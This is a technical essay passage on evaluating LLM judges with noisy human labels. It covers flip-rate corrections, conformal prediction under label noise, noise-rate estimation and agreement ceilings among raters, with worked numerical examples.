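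Knowing the flip rate doesn't solve the problem. In the guessing example, a developer who knew that 10% of labels were wrong and applied the formula for independent errors would conclude that the judge made no mistakes. The correction for human error in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explicitly assumes that the judge and the annotator err independently given the correct answer. According to the paper, error rates estimated from imperfect labels without a correction describe agreement with the annotator.

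### The flip rate among accepted items

In all these formulas, $\rho$ is the flip rate among accepted items. A developer is more likely to know the rate for the whole dataset, and the two rates can differ because the judge's confidence determines which items it accepts.

Suppose raters mislabel 5% of easy items and 25% of hard ones, and half the items are easy. Raters then mislabel 15% of all items. If the judge accepts 80% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones, raters mislabel 9% of the accepted items. Jung and colleagues' finding that people agree more often on accepted items suggests that label errors are less common among them.

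The flip rate can also be higher among accepted items, if whatever makes the judge confident also misleads the raters. For example, a judge that is most confident when one answer is much longer would accept many of the items on which raters wrongly prefer the longer answer. Simulated Annotators could have this problem too, since its confidence is high when the judge predicts that several people would agree, and people can agree on a mistake. If the judge accepts half of the items and these include all the wrong labels, an overall flip rate of 8% becomes 16% among accepted items, and the worst-case true error at 10% disagreement rises from 18% to 26%.

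### Why wrong labels usually enlarge prediction sets

Wrong labels affect split conformal prediction through the threshold $\hat q$, which is a quantile of the scores $1 - \hat p(y \mid x)$ on the calibration set. Einbinder and colleagues argue that wrong labels usually raise this threshold. If a rater picks the wrong label by accident, the judge will probably have given that label a low probability, so its score is high. More high scores raise the quantile, which makes the prediction sets larger.

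Suppose a judge picks the correct label on 93% of 500 binary calibration items. With correct labels, about 465 scores are below 0.5. The 451st smallest score, which becomes $\hat q$ for a 90% target, is therefore below 0.5, and no prediction set contains both labels. If 5% of the labels flip at random, the judge matches only about 443 of them. The 451st smallest score now comes from an item where the judge didn't pick the recorded label, so $\hat q$ rises above 0.5 and the items on which the judge is least confident get both labels.

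The general result appears in the journal version of the paper, by Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*. Write $s$ for the score of a new item's true label and $\tilde s$ for the score of the label that a rater would record. If $P(\tilde s \leq t) \leq P(s \leq t)$ for every $t$, a condition called stochastic dominance, then

$$P(s \leq \hat q) \;\geq\; P(\tilde s \leq \hat q) \;\geq\; 1-\alpha.$$

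The first inequality follows from the assumption at $t = \hat q$, which is valid because $\hat q$ depends only on the calibration set. The second is the ordinary conformal guarantee for recorded labels. So the prediction set contains the true label with at least the guaranteed probability.

Two propositions in the 2022 preprint give conditions under which this works. Both assume that, with probability $\epsilon$, a label drawn uniformly from all $K$ labels replaces the true one.

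- Proposition 1 uses a cumulative score, which adds up the probabilities of the label in question and of all labels that the model ranks above it. It requires the model to rank the labels of each item in the same order as their actual probabilities of being recorded.
- Proposition 2 uses the score $1 - \hat p(y \mid x)$. Here the model's probabilities must equal the actual ones, and $\epsilon$ can be at most $(1-1/K)^2$. For binary labels that is 1/4, which means a flip rate of at most 12.5%, since half of the replacements leave the label unchanged.

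The journal version relaxes these conditions. A correct ranking is enough for either score, and any noise is allowed if it moves each label's probability towards $1/K$ without changing the ranking. The flip rate can therefore vary between items.

Even so, a correct ranking is a strong requirement for a binary judge. If every item has one correct label and raters usually find it, a judge that ranks the two labels correctly on every item never picks the wrong one, so the theorem would cover only judges that don't need a guarantee. Stochastic dominance requires much less. With two labels and independent label flips at a constant rate, it holds as long as the judge is right at least half the time above every confidence level, which should be true of most usable judges. As with accepted verdicts, the critical assumption is that the flips are independent of the judge's mistakes.

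### When coverage falls

Proposition 5 in the preprint shows that no guarantee of this kind can hold for every score. Whenever the recorded labels have a different distribution from the true ones, some score function gives lower coverage when calibrated on the recorded labels than on the true ones. The proof uses a score that is 0 for labels raters record too often and 1 for labels they record too rarely.

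A judge that ignores its input can produce a score function like this one, which Einbinder and colleagues describe as adversarially chosen. Suppose that 15% of outputs are toxic and that raters miss nearly half of these, so they label only 8% of outputs as toxic. The judge gives "toxic" the same low probability for every output. About 460 of the 500 calibration labels are "not toxic" and have the low score, so $\hat q$ takes the low value and every prediction set is {not toxic}. These sets cover the true label 85% of the time instead of 90%. With correct labels, only about 425 items would have the low score, so $\hat q$ would take the high value and every set would contain both labels.

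A developer who knows the size of the noise can compensate by making the target stricter. Einbinder and colleagues measure the noise by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Both versions of their paper add a multiple of this distance to $\alpha$, which must be a sign error. A larger $\alpha$ makes the sets smaller, so the term has to be subtracted.

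A simpler bound uses the flip rate $\rho$, the probability that a new item's true and recorded labels differ. Coverage of the true label is at least $1 - \alpha - \rho$, whatever the pattern of errors. With $\rho = 0.08$, a developer who wants 90% coverage could set the target at 98% and use the 491st smallest score instead of the 451st. If the flip rate is 10% or more, this approach requires including every label. Einbinder and colleagues doubt that their adjustment is very useful, because the total variation distance is hard to estimate.

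### What the experiments found

In the main experiment with real annotators, Einbinder and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on 2,000 photographs from CIFAR-10H with one annotator's label each, and tested it on the other 8,000 against the majority of about 50 annotators. This treats the majority as the truth, which is reasonable for easily recognized things like frogs and trucks. Coverage was about 93% for a 90% target. The classifier itself matched about 93% of the majority labels and 90% of the single annotators' labels. Since single annotators were wrong on about 5% of photographs, these rounded figures imply that the classifier repeated at most roughly a fifth of their mistakes.

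They also generated artificial data with ten classes and corrupted 5% of the training and calibration labels in various ways. "Plain score" in the table means $1 - \hat p(y \mid x)$.

| Label errors | Coverage of the true label (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, one annotator | About 93% |
| Artificial, uniform random flips | About 94% |
| Artificial, confusion between similar classes | Above 90%, much as with uniform flips |
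| Artificial, rarest classes relabelled as the most frequent | Below 90% |
| Artificial, the most commonly confused pairs swapped | About 89% with a neural network |
| Artificial, labels changed to match the model's mistakes | About 85% with the plain score, 87% with the cumulative score |
| Artificial, worst possible errors for the score | About 85% |

The last row matches the simple bound, since $0.90 - 0.05 = 0.85$. Relabelling rare classes as frequent ones imitates annotators who overlook rare medical abnormalities. The most relevant row for LLM judges is the one where the labels copy the model's mistakes. With the plain score, this does about as much damage as deliberately chosen errors. If a judge has learned the raters' biases, its mistakes will coincide with theirs even when nobody is attacking, although Einbinder and colleagues consider such cases pathological and unlikely without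 a malicious attacker.

Numeric ratings follow a similar pattern. The researchers took photographs rated for beauty from 1 to 10, calibrated on the mean of ten raters, and tested against the mean of about 200. The intervals were wider than necessary and contained the larger group's mean more often than promised. In simulations, however, coverage fell when the errors pushed all scores upwards or pulled them towards the average. Raters who avoid both ends of a scale would cause the second kind of error.

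The journal version extends the analysis to other measures of error, such as the false-negative rate, the share of an item's true labels that are missing from the prediction set. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on 105 images of everyday scenes, for which annotators had missed or wrongly added about 1.75 labels per image. The false-negative rate on 40,000 images with reference annotations still stayed within its target. It also stayed within target in a test with composite images where 40% of the individual labels were wrong, although that test violated an assumption of the theory.

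These extensions average the error over all items and require a loss that never rises as the prediction set grows. They do not cover the disagreement risk among accepted verdicts, because changing the threshold also changes which items are averaged. The formulas for $e$ and $d$ are therefore a better guide for a selective judge.

### Is correction usually unnecessary?

In 2022, Einbinder and colleagues concluded that correcting for label noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases. They have since narrowed this claim. The title of a 2023 summary by Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise*, limits it to noise that spreads the labels out. In the journal version, they add that it is more realistic to assume that some labels turn into particular others than that labels flip uniformly, and that in this case nobody can tell which noise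 preserves coverage without making assumptions about the model and the score. Three of the six researchers behind the journal version, Feldman, Bates and Romano, proposed corrections in *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (2026).

The main critics are Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*. They study a version of conformal prediction that sets a separate threshold for each label $k$, using only the items recorded as $k$. They define a coverage inflation factor,

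$$\Delta_k(t) = P\big(s(x,k) \leq t \mid y = k\big) - P\big(s(x,k) \leq t \mid \tilde y = k\big),$$

where $s(x,k)$ is the score of label $k$ on item $x$, $y$ is the true label and $\tilde y$ the recorded one. Coverage for items whose true label is $k$ equals $1-\alpha$ plus the average of $\Delta_k$ at the chosen threshold, apart from a small term that shrinks with the calibration set. This holds for any kind of label error. If the factor is positive, the sets are larger than they need to be, and if it is negative, they miss the true label too often.

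Sesia and colleagues agree that the factor is often positive. They prove that it can't be negative if the errors depend only on the true label and if items that truly belong to $k$ tend to get lower scores for $k$ than other items do. But they object that it is unclear how to check the second condition in practice. They also consider needlessly large sets a problem in themselves, while the original paper largely accepts them in exchange for robustness.

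Their approach handles some class-dependent errors well. In the toxicity example, separate thresholds would give every output both labels, so the coverage guarantee would hold, although the sets would be useless. Errors that depend on the item are harder to handle. The first condition holds if raters overlook a random tenth of toxic outputs, but not if they overlook mainly sarcastic ones. Most methods that invert the noise share this limitation. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) assumes that errors depend only on the true label, and *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) assumes uniform noise at a known rate.

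The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about which errors are common enough to worry about. The answer for photographs of animals and vehicles may not apply to preferences between chatbot responses.

### What kind of errors do preference labels contain?

Recent work on preference data mostly assumes that errors depend on the item. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates labels that flip more often when the two options are close, and calls this more realistic than uniform noise. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the probability of a flip depends on the content and on how the two responses are related. Both are modelling choices, not measurements. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026) has some direct evidence, from an agreement study that suggests human errors are concentrated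 on near-ties. But its raters compared ways of dividing an image into regions, which is far from judging text. Raters can also make errors on easy comparisons, by clicking carelessly or swapping the two options, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out.

Human errors make the guarantee too lenient only if there are items on which both the raters and the judge favour the wrong answer. Careless clicks have nothing to do with the judge, so they make the certificate too strict. On near-ties, the rater and the judge may both be close to guessing, which lowers the observed disagreement below what the independent formula gives, but not below the true error. The critics are right that human errors depend on the item, but this alone doesn't make the guarantee too lenient.

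Indirect evidence suggests that wrong labels are common. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers trained a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would like them, on the human labels in HH-RLHF and TL;DR. The model contradicted 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. When the researchers flipped these labels, a language model trained on the flipped versions improved more than one trained on the originals. Some of the flipped labels may have been sincere minority views rather than mistakes, so these percentages are only rough estimates of the flip rate. They also leave out biases that raters share, because a reward model trained on biased labels learns those biases too.

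If a fifth of TL;DR labels were wrong independently of the judge, even a perfect judge would disagree with 20% of them. Yet Jung and colleagues kept disagreement on accepted TL;DR items within 10% in about nine runs out of ten. The low disagreement may have harmless causes, since they used the majority label of a small panel, which should contain fewer errors, and the judges probably abstained on many of the items that raters found hard. But disagreement would also be low if the judges repeated the raters' mistakes.

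A second review of the labels could distinguish these explanations if it included items on which the judge and the rater agree, which the review in *Calibration Is Not Verification* did not. In the earlier example with 10% disagreement and 8% wrong labels, about 0.2% of the agreed verdicts would be wrong if the judge and the rater made mistakes independently, and almost 9% in the worst case. Checking 100 randomly chosen agreements would usually be enough to tell these two extremes apart, as long as the reviewers don't share the original raters' bias.

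## Can label errors be corrected for?

A developer who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct for the errors if the raters and the judge make their mistakes independently. The corrected figure is less precise than the raw one, and it can be badly wrong if the judge repeats the raters' mistakes.

For accepted binary verdicts, recall that independent mistakes give an observed disagreement of $d = e + \rho(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the judge's true error and $\rho$ the flip rate. Solving for $e$ gives

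$$\hat e = \frac{d-\rho}{1-2\rho}.$$

A more general version allows the two labels to have different error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1978 result by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

With $d = 0.14$ and $\rho = 0.10$, the estimate is $0.04/0.8 = 0.05$. If $d$ comes from about 500 accepted items, its 95% margin is roughly ±0.03. Dividing by 0.8 widens this to ±0.0375, so the true error could be from about 1% to 9%. At a flip rate of 30%, the original ±0.03 would be multiplied by 2.5. At 50%, the labels carry no information.

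This margin treats $\rho$ as exact. In the example, raising $\rho$ by one percentage point lowers the estimate by about 1.1 points, so overestimating $\rho$ makes the judge look better than it is. An estimate below zero suggests that $\rho$ is too high, that the mistakes aren't independent, or that the sample was unlucky. A plausible estimate doesn't show that the mistakes are independent.

The developer can instead get a guarantee by adjusting the target. Under independence, $e \leq \alpha$ is equivalent to $d \leq \alpha + \rho(1-2\alpha)$, which is 18% when $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are both 10%. With 200 accepted items and $\delta = 0.1$, the binomial test then allows 28 disagreements instead of 14. This raises the share of calibration sets in which a perfect judge passes from 9.3% to about 97%. But if the flip rate is really 5%, a judge with a true error of 14.4% just meets the relaxed target.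 A developer with a range of plausible values for $\rho$ should therefore use the lowest. As before, $\rho$ is the rate among accepted items, so it can change with the threshold.

### The same correction for prediction sets

Now let there be $K$ labels, and suppose that with probability $\beta$ a uniform draw from all of them replaces the correct one. (With two labels, this is a flip rate of $\beta/2$.) A label that survives is in the prediction set as often as the true label is. A random label is in the set with a probability equal to the mean set size divided by $K$. Therefore

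$$\text{clean coverage} = \frac{\text{noisy coverage} - \beta \times \text{mean set size}/K}{1-\beta}.$$

For example, a judge might assign one of five grades, with $\beta = 0.2$, and produce sets that average three grades and cover 90% of the recorded grades. Its clean coverage would then be $(0.90 - 0.2 \times 0.6)/0.8 = 97.5\%$. The sets are larger than 90% clean coverage requires, so the threshold can be lowered.

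Lowering the threshold also lowers the mean set size, so the corrected threshold can't be read off as a single quantile. The procedure in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* tries many thresholds, computes the noisy coverage and mean set size at each, and picks one where the estimated clean coverage is 90%. If the sets hold two grades on average at that threshold, the matching noisy coverage is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 80\%$. With 500 calibration items, the threshold drops from the 451st smallest score to about the 400th. The correction raises the threshold only if the sets contain more than 90% of all labels on average.

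The formula explains why uniform noise can inflate uncorrected sets so much. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a good classifier, clean coverage is close to 100%, which contributes 80 points of noisy coverage. To reach 90%, the sets must also include half of the random labels, so they must contain about half of all labels. In the paper's experiments, the sets contained 5.1 labels out of 10, 50.5 out of 100 and about 500 out of 1,000. For a judge with two labels, half is just one label, so the inflation is much smaller.

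### How much of the guarantee survives

The corrected threshold depends on estimates, so the simple argument about ranks no longer applies. The methods with a formal guarantee compensate by adding a margin $\Delta$ to the coverage target. For uniform noise, the many-classes paper uses

$$\Delta = \frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The square root bounds how far the two estimated curves can differ from the true ones at any threshold, and the fraction in front is the factor by which the inversion magnifies those errors. If the estimated clean coverage is at least $1-\alpha+\Delta$, then the true clean coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set.

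Sesia and colleagues allow errors to depend on the true label, so raters may miss toxic outputs more often than they flag harmless ones. Their method needs a noise matrix $M$, whose entry $M_{kl}$ is the probability that an item recorded as $k$ truly belongs to $l$. The scores of items recorded as $k$ are a mixture of the true classes' scores, weighted by the entries of $M$. Inverting the matrix separates the mixture and gives an estimate of the coverage inflation factor at every threshold. The method then sets each label's threshold so that the recorded coverage plus the estimated inflation reaches the target, with a margin. The guarantee holds separately for each true label, on average over calibration sets, even if the judge is inaccurate.

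Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, start with a broader model, where an unknown fraction $\varepsilon$ of the calibration data comes from a different distribution. They prove that coverage of clean data can differ from the target by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest gap between the two score distributions, apart from the usual $1/(n+1)$. In their simulations with numeric labels, coverage rose when the contaminated values were more scattered than the clean ones and fell when they were less scattered. Raters who copied the judge's scores would also lower coverage. For categorical labels, they add a correction that uses a noise matrix.

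The many-classes paper points out that all three methods compute the same threshold before applying a margin. By its formulas, a binary judge with 500 calibration items, equally common labels and a 10% flip rate needs a margin of about 3 percentage points with Clarkson and colleagues' method and 6 with that of Sesia and colleagues. The paper's own method needs 9 at $\delta = 0.1$, which raises a 90% target to 99%. Part of the difference is that the first two guarantees hold on average over calibration sets, while the third holds for nine sets in ten. The third method's margin doesn't grow with the number of labels, but this advantage matters little for a judge that answers A or B.

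Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, correct each score instead of the coverage curve. They replace the score of the recorded label with

$$\hat s = (1-\beta)\,s(x,\tilde y) + \beta\,\bar s(x),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the recorded label and $\bar s(x)$ is the average score of all labels. They take the usual quantile of these values as the threshold, but compare it with the ordinary scores when they form the sets. This gives smaller sets, but no proof that they cover the true label.

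The method can miss its coverage target. For example, if a binary judge always gives its pick a probability of 65% and is right 85% of the time, 90% coverage requires both labels in every set. With $\beta = 0.2$, the judge differs from 22% of the recorded labels. Each of those labels has an ordinary score of 0.65 and an adjusted score of $0.8 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.62$, which becomes the threshold. The label that the judge didn't pick still scores 0.65, so no set includes it and coverage is 85%.

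The results below are for image classifiers with $\beta = 0.2$ and a 90% target. Those for 10 and 100 classes come from the same experiments, in which clean labels gave sets averaging 1.1 labels for 10 classes and 6.5 for 100.

| Method | Assumed errors | Required knowledge | Guarantee for true labels | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sesia and colleagues | Depend only on the true label | Noise matrix, or a confidence region for it | For each true label, on average over calibration sets | 1.5 of 10; all 100 of 100 |
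| Clarkson and colleagues | Depend only on the true label | Noise matrix and label frequencies | Over all items, on average over calibration sets | 1.2 of 10; 25.7 of 100 |
| Penso and Goldberger | Uniform | $\beta$, known or estimated | None for the recommended version | 3.9 of 8 tissue types, against 5.1 uncorrected |
| *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* | Uniform | $\beta$ | Over all items, in a share $1-\delta$ of calibration sets | 1.3 of 10; 9.0 of 100 |

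Without any margin, the corrected threshold gave 89% to 90% coverage in nearly all of these experiments. So the margins are very cautious, and a developer with a few hundred labels may prefer to leave them out and accept an approximate result.

A cruder correction requires knowing only the share of labels that are corrupted. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) reports an earlier result that replaces $\alpha$ with $\alpha(1-\varepsilon)$. If errors affect a random 8% of items, the other 92% are a fair sample of clean data, and the number of misses among them can't exceed the total number of misses. A developer who wants 90% coverage on clean labels can then aim for 90.8%, which means using the 455th of 500 scores. The bound for arbitrary errors required aiming for 98%, which meant using the 491st. The wrong labels can be anything, even the ones the judge scores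 highest, as long as the errors don't concentrate on items that the judge gets wrong.

### Where the noise rate comes from

Sometimes the noise rate is known by design. In *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (Penso, Goldberger and colleagues, 2025), people randomise their labels with a published probability before sending them, so that nobody can tell what any one person answered. This noise satisfies the uniform model exactly, but inverting it recovers only the labels people chose before randomising, including their mistakes.

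For ordinary human error, the cheapest evidence is a second label on the same items. If two raters independently make mistakes at the same rate, they agree with probability $a = (1-\rho)^2 + \rho^2$, so

$$\rho = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

The 82% agreement from the first section gives $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.10$. With about 630 doubly labelled items, the margin is ±0.03 on $a$ and about ±0.019 on $\rho$. If these items are separate from the ones used to measure $d$, the margin on the judge's corrected error grows from ±0.0375 to about ±0.043.

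Two raters aren't enough to estimate their error rates if those rates differ, because an agreement of 82% also fits one perfect rater and one who is wrong 18% of the time. Three raters are enough if each does better than chance. For instance, pairwise agreement of 86%, 77% and 74% fits only error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

Dawid and Skene generalised this idea in 1979. In their model, every item has one true label, every rater has a table of probabilities for recording each label given the true one, and the raters err independently once the true label is fixed. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

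1. Estimate each rater's error table by comparing that rater's answers with the current guesses.
2. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item, giving more weight to reliable raters.

If two labels are equally common, and the best of the three raters above says B while the other two say A, the odds in favour of A are $(0.05/0.95) \times (0.9/0.1) \times (0.8/0.2) \approx 1.9$, so A has a probability of about 65%. A simple vote would record A but not the roughly 35% chance that A is wrong. The model can handle raters who label different items, and raters who miss one label more often than the other.

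A third source is a small subset that experts have checked. Sesia and colleagues compare how often a classifier's predictions match the noisy labels with how often they match the clean ones. In a balanced binary case, if a judge matches 95% of expert labels and 86% of crowd labels, then $\rho = (0.95-0.86)/(2 \times 0.95-1) = 0.10$. The experts and the crowd can label different items. But if the judge repeats the crowd's mistakes, it matches more of the crowd labels and the estimate of $\rho$ is too low.

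Reliable experts can also measure the judge's error rate directly. If they check its verdicts on 100 randomly chosen accepted items and find a 5% error rate, the margin of error is about ±4.3 percentage points. This is as precise as the corrected estimate from more than a thousand crowd-labelled items, and it doesn't assume independence. Sesia and colleagues estimate the noise instead, arguing that clean labels are often too scarce to set a separate threshold for each category. This argument is stronger for a classifier with many categories than for a judge with two.

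### When the noise rate is uncertain or varies between items

Estimating the noise rate adds uncertainty to the guarantee. Sesia and colleagues account for this by using a confidence region for the inverse of the noise matrix to set a more cautious threshold. Their guarantee still holds if the region comes from separate data. In simulations with $\beta = 0.2$, coverage stayed valid even with loose bounds on the noise, but looser bounds produced larger sets.

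Penso and Goldberger estimate the noise level while training the classifier, and Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, do something similar for numeric labels. Their model predicts a person's age from a medical image, along with the variance of the recorded age. On the easiest images, nearly all the remaining variance should be label noise, so they estimate the noise by averaging the lowest 1% of predicted variances. This gave estimates of 0.205 and 0.314 where the true noise levels were 0.2 and 0.3. In a separate test on chest X-rays, assuming a noise level of 0.25 when the true level was 0.2 lowered coverage to 88.5%, below the 90% target. Most developers can't use this approach for an LLM judge, because they haven't trained the judge on the noisy labels.

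As in the earlier guessing example, correcting with the right average flip rate can still give the wrong judge error if the same items are hard for both the judge and the raters. Suppose half the items are easy, and the judge errs on 2% of them and raters on 5%. The other half are hard, and the judge errs on 20% and raters on 25%. The overall disagreement is 20.9% and the average flip rate is 15%, so the formula gives a judge error of 8.4%, when the true figure is 11%. Applying the formula to each half separately gives the true judge error rates, 2% and 20%. A developer who can sort items by difficulty and estimate a flip rate for each group can therefore correct for this kind of dependence.

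### When 82% agreement has another cause

Grouping items doesn't help if nobody has noticed the relevant group. Suppose that on 10% of items, both raters and the judge choose the longer answer although it is worse. On the other items, each rater independently errs about 11% of the time and the judge 5%. The raters still agree on 82% of items, so the formula for repeated labels estimates each rater's error rate as $\rho = 0.10$, although the true rate is about 20%. The judge disagrees with a rater on 13.6% of items, which gives a corrected estimate of 4.5% for the judge's error, while its true error is 14.5%.

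These figures are almost the same as in the opening example, where the judge was wrong 5% of the time. No calculation based on disagreement and repeated labels can tell the two cases apart. Dawid and Skene's model also fails, because it treats a mistake that most raters share as the truth. Adding more raters with the same bias would only increase the probability the model assigns to the mistake. Experts without the bias would reveal the problem, but a developer who then used the correct flip rate of 20% would get a negative error rate for the judge.

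The formula also fails if the raters hold different views. If they were unanimous on 64% of items and evenly split on the rest, two random raters would agree 82% of the time. A judge that matches every unanimous answer and picks either side on the other items would disagree with a random rater on 18% of items. With $\rho = 0.10$, the correction turns this into an "error rate" of 10%, although the judge has never contradicted a unanimous answer. There is no hidden true label for the correction to recover. The 18% comes from a limit on how well any judge can match a random rater, which the next section examines.

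### Corrections that treat human labels as exact

Much of the literature on correcting LLM evaluations has the opposite concern. It takes the human labels as the truth and corrects the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues want to estimate the share $\theta$ of responses that are correct. If the judge accepts a correct response with probability $q_1$ and rejects an incorrect one with probability $q_0$, and it marks a share $p$ of all responses as correct, then

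$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a system that is right half the time appears to be right 60% of the time, and the formula corrects this to 50%. Because $q_0$ and $q_1$ are estimated from a limited human-labelled sample, Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty in both estimates in the confidence interval. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena win rates for six models. The 95% intervals contained the win rate based on human votes in 95% to 99% of runs, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

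*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to certifying that a model's failure rate is below $\alpha$. The method converts $\alpha$ into a limit on the share of responses that the judge flags, then tightens that limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. One setting has $\alpha = 25\%$, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. For a judge that flags 90% of failures and 10% of acceptable responses, the unadjusted limit is 30%. With typical estimates from the 100 human labels, the formula lowers it to about 25%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 19%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a failure rate of about 24% would be low enough to certify.

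Any errors in the human labels carry over into these methods' estimates. Suppose 80% of responses are correct and the judge is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect responses, so it marks 77% as correct. The human labels have a flip rate of 10%, and the calibration set contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses. Measured against these labels, the judge appears right only 86% of the time, and the formula returns $0.63/0.72 = 87.5\%$, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected 77%. If the calibration set had the same mix as the test data, the formula would return 74%, the share that the human raters would mark as correct.

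The two kinds of correction can be combined if the human and judge errors are independent. Correcting the labels first brings the judge's measured accuracy from 86% back to 95%, and Lee and colleagues' formula then gives the true value of 80%.

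## How much agreement is possible when raters disagree?

A judge gives one verdict per item, so when raters split on an item, any verdict contradicts some of them. The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement that any judge could reach with a given human target on a given set of items. The ceilings below take the split between raters as given, whatever caused it, whereas the corrections for label errors treat disagreement as something to remove.

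### Matching one random rater

If the judge's verdict on an item is $f(x)$, a randomly drawn rater agrees with it with probability $p(f(x) \mid x)$. The best verdict is therefore the most common label, and over a set of items no judge can do better than

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_y p(y \mid x)\big].$$

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) states the same limit as a lowest possible error of $1-C$. If raters are unanimous on half of the items and split 70/30 on the rest, the ceiling is 85%.

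Two independent raters both give label $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x)^2$, so they agree with each other at the rate

$$A = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y p(y \mid x)^2\Big].$$

With two labels, let $m$ be the larger share on an item. The best judge beats a second rater on that item by

$$m - \big[m^2 + (1-m)^2\big] = (1-m)(2m-1),$$

which is never negative, because $m$ is at least one half. So $C$ is never below $A$. The gap is zero on unanimous and evenly split items and peaks at 12.5 percentage points when raters split 75/25. On a 70/30 item, two raters agree 58% of the time, while a judge that picks the majority label agrees with a rater 70% of the time.

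The judge has this advantage because it always chooses the majority's answer. A judge that copied the pool's split, choosing A in 70% of runs and B in 30%, would agree with the next rater only 58% of the time.

This ceiling applies to judges that are given only the item. A judge that was also told who the rater was could predict that person's minority views and exceed the ceiling. As Inoshita stresses, a ceiling applies only to a specific pool of raters, set of guidelines and set of labels.

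### Agreement between raters as a supposed ceiling

Researchers have often treated $A$ as the limit. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) repeats the idea, but in its results with three possible grades, GPT-4 matched the reference grades more often than the expert raters did.

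Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found well-known papers and university lectures claiming that agreement between annotators is the upper limit on a model's performance, and tested the claim with simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single variable, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond that expected by chance, averaged about 0.35 between the model and the annotators and 0.16 between the two annotators.

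In a second set of simulations, the annotators had different thresholds for a positive label, and some of them also used a variable that the model couldn't see. The model still agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other in a broad range of conditions, as long as the hidden variable didn't matter too much. So a judge that agrees with raters as often as they agree with each other may be well below the highest agreement possible.

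### What 82% agreement allows

A developer with two labels per item can estimate $A$ but not $C$. For binary labels, though, $A$ limits where $C$ can be:

$$A \;\leq\; C \;\leq\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The upper limit comes from assuming that every item has the same split and solving $A = m^2 + (1-m)^2$ for $m$. The resulting curve is concave, so a mixture of different splits with the same overall $A$ always has a lower ceiling.

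In the earlier example of two raters who agree on 82% of items, the ceiling on a judge's agreement can be at either limit, 82% or 90%. It is 82% if raters are unanimous on 64% of items and evenly split on the rest, and 90% if they split 90/10 on every item.

Adding a third rater would not distinguish these two cases, because three raters would be unanimous on 73% of items in both. Five raters would distinguish them, because they would split 3–2 on 22.5% of items in the first case and about 8% in the second.

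With $K$ possible labels, the upper limit becomes $\big[1+\sqrt{(K-1)(KA-1)}\big]/K$, and the lower limit is still $A$.

### Matching a majority

Each item has a fixed majority label unless the pool of raters splits exactly in half, so a judge could match that label on every item, however close the votes are. A judge could also, in principle, match the label distribution by reporting 70/30 on an item where the pool splits 70/30. Disagreement among raters can make both targets harder to learn, but it doesn't limit how closely a judge can match them.

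High agreement with the pool's majority can go with low agreement with individuals. Suppose every item splits 70/30 and a judge matches the majority on 95% of them. A random rater agrees with it at the rate

$$0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 68\%.$$

The correction for independent label flips reverses this calculation. With an observed disagreement of 32% and $\rho = 0.3$, it gives a judge that disagrees with the majority on $0.02/0.4 = 5\%$ of items. The correction assumes that the judge disagrees with the majority equally often on close and lopsided items, but real judges probably do so more often on close ones.

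Most developers have only the majority vote of a small panel, which can differ from the majority of the full rater pool. If the pool splits 70/30 on an item, a panel of three matches the pool's majority with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 78.4\%$, and a panel of five with probability 83.7%. These are also the highest expected agreement rates for a judge scored against such panels on these items.

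| Split in the pool | Two raters agree | Ceiling: one random rater | Ceiling: majority of three | Ceiling: majority of five | Ceiling: pool's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 52% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 100% |
| 70/30 | 58% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 100% |
| 80/20 | 68% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 100% |
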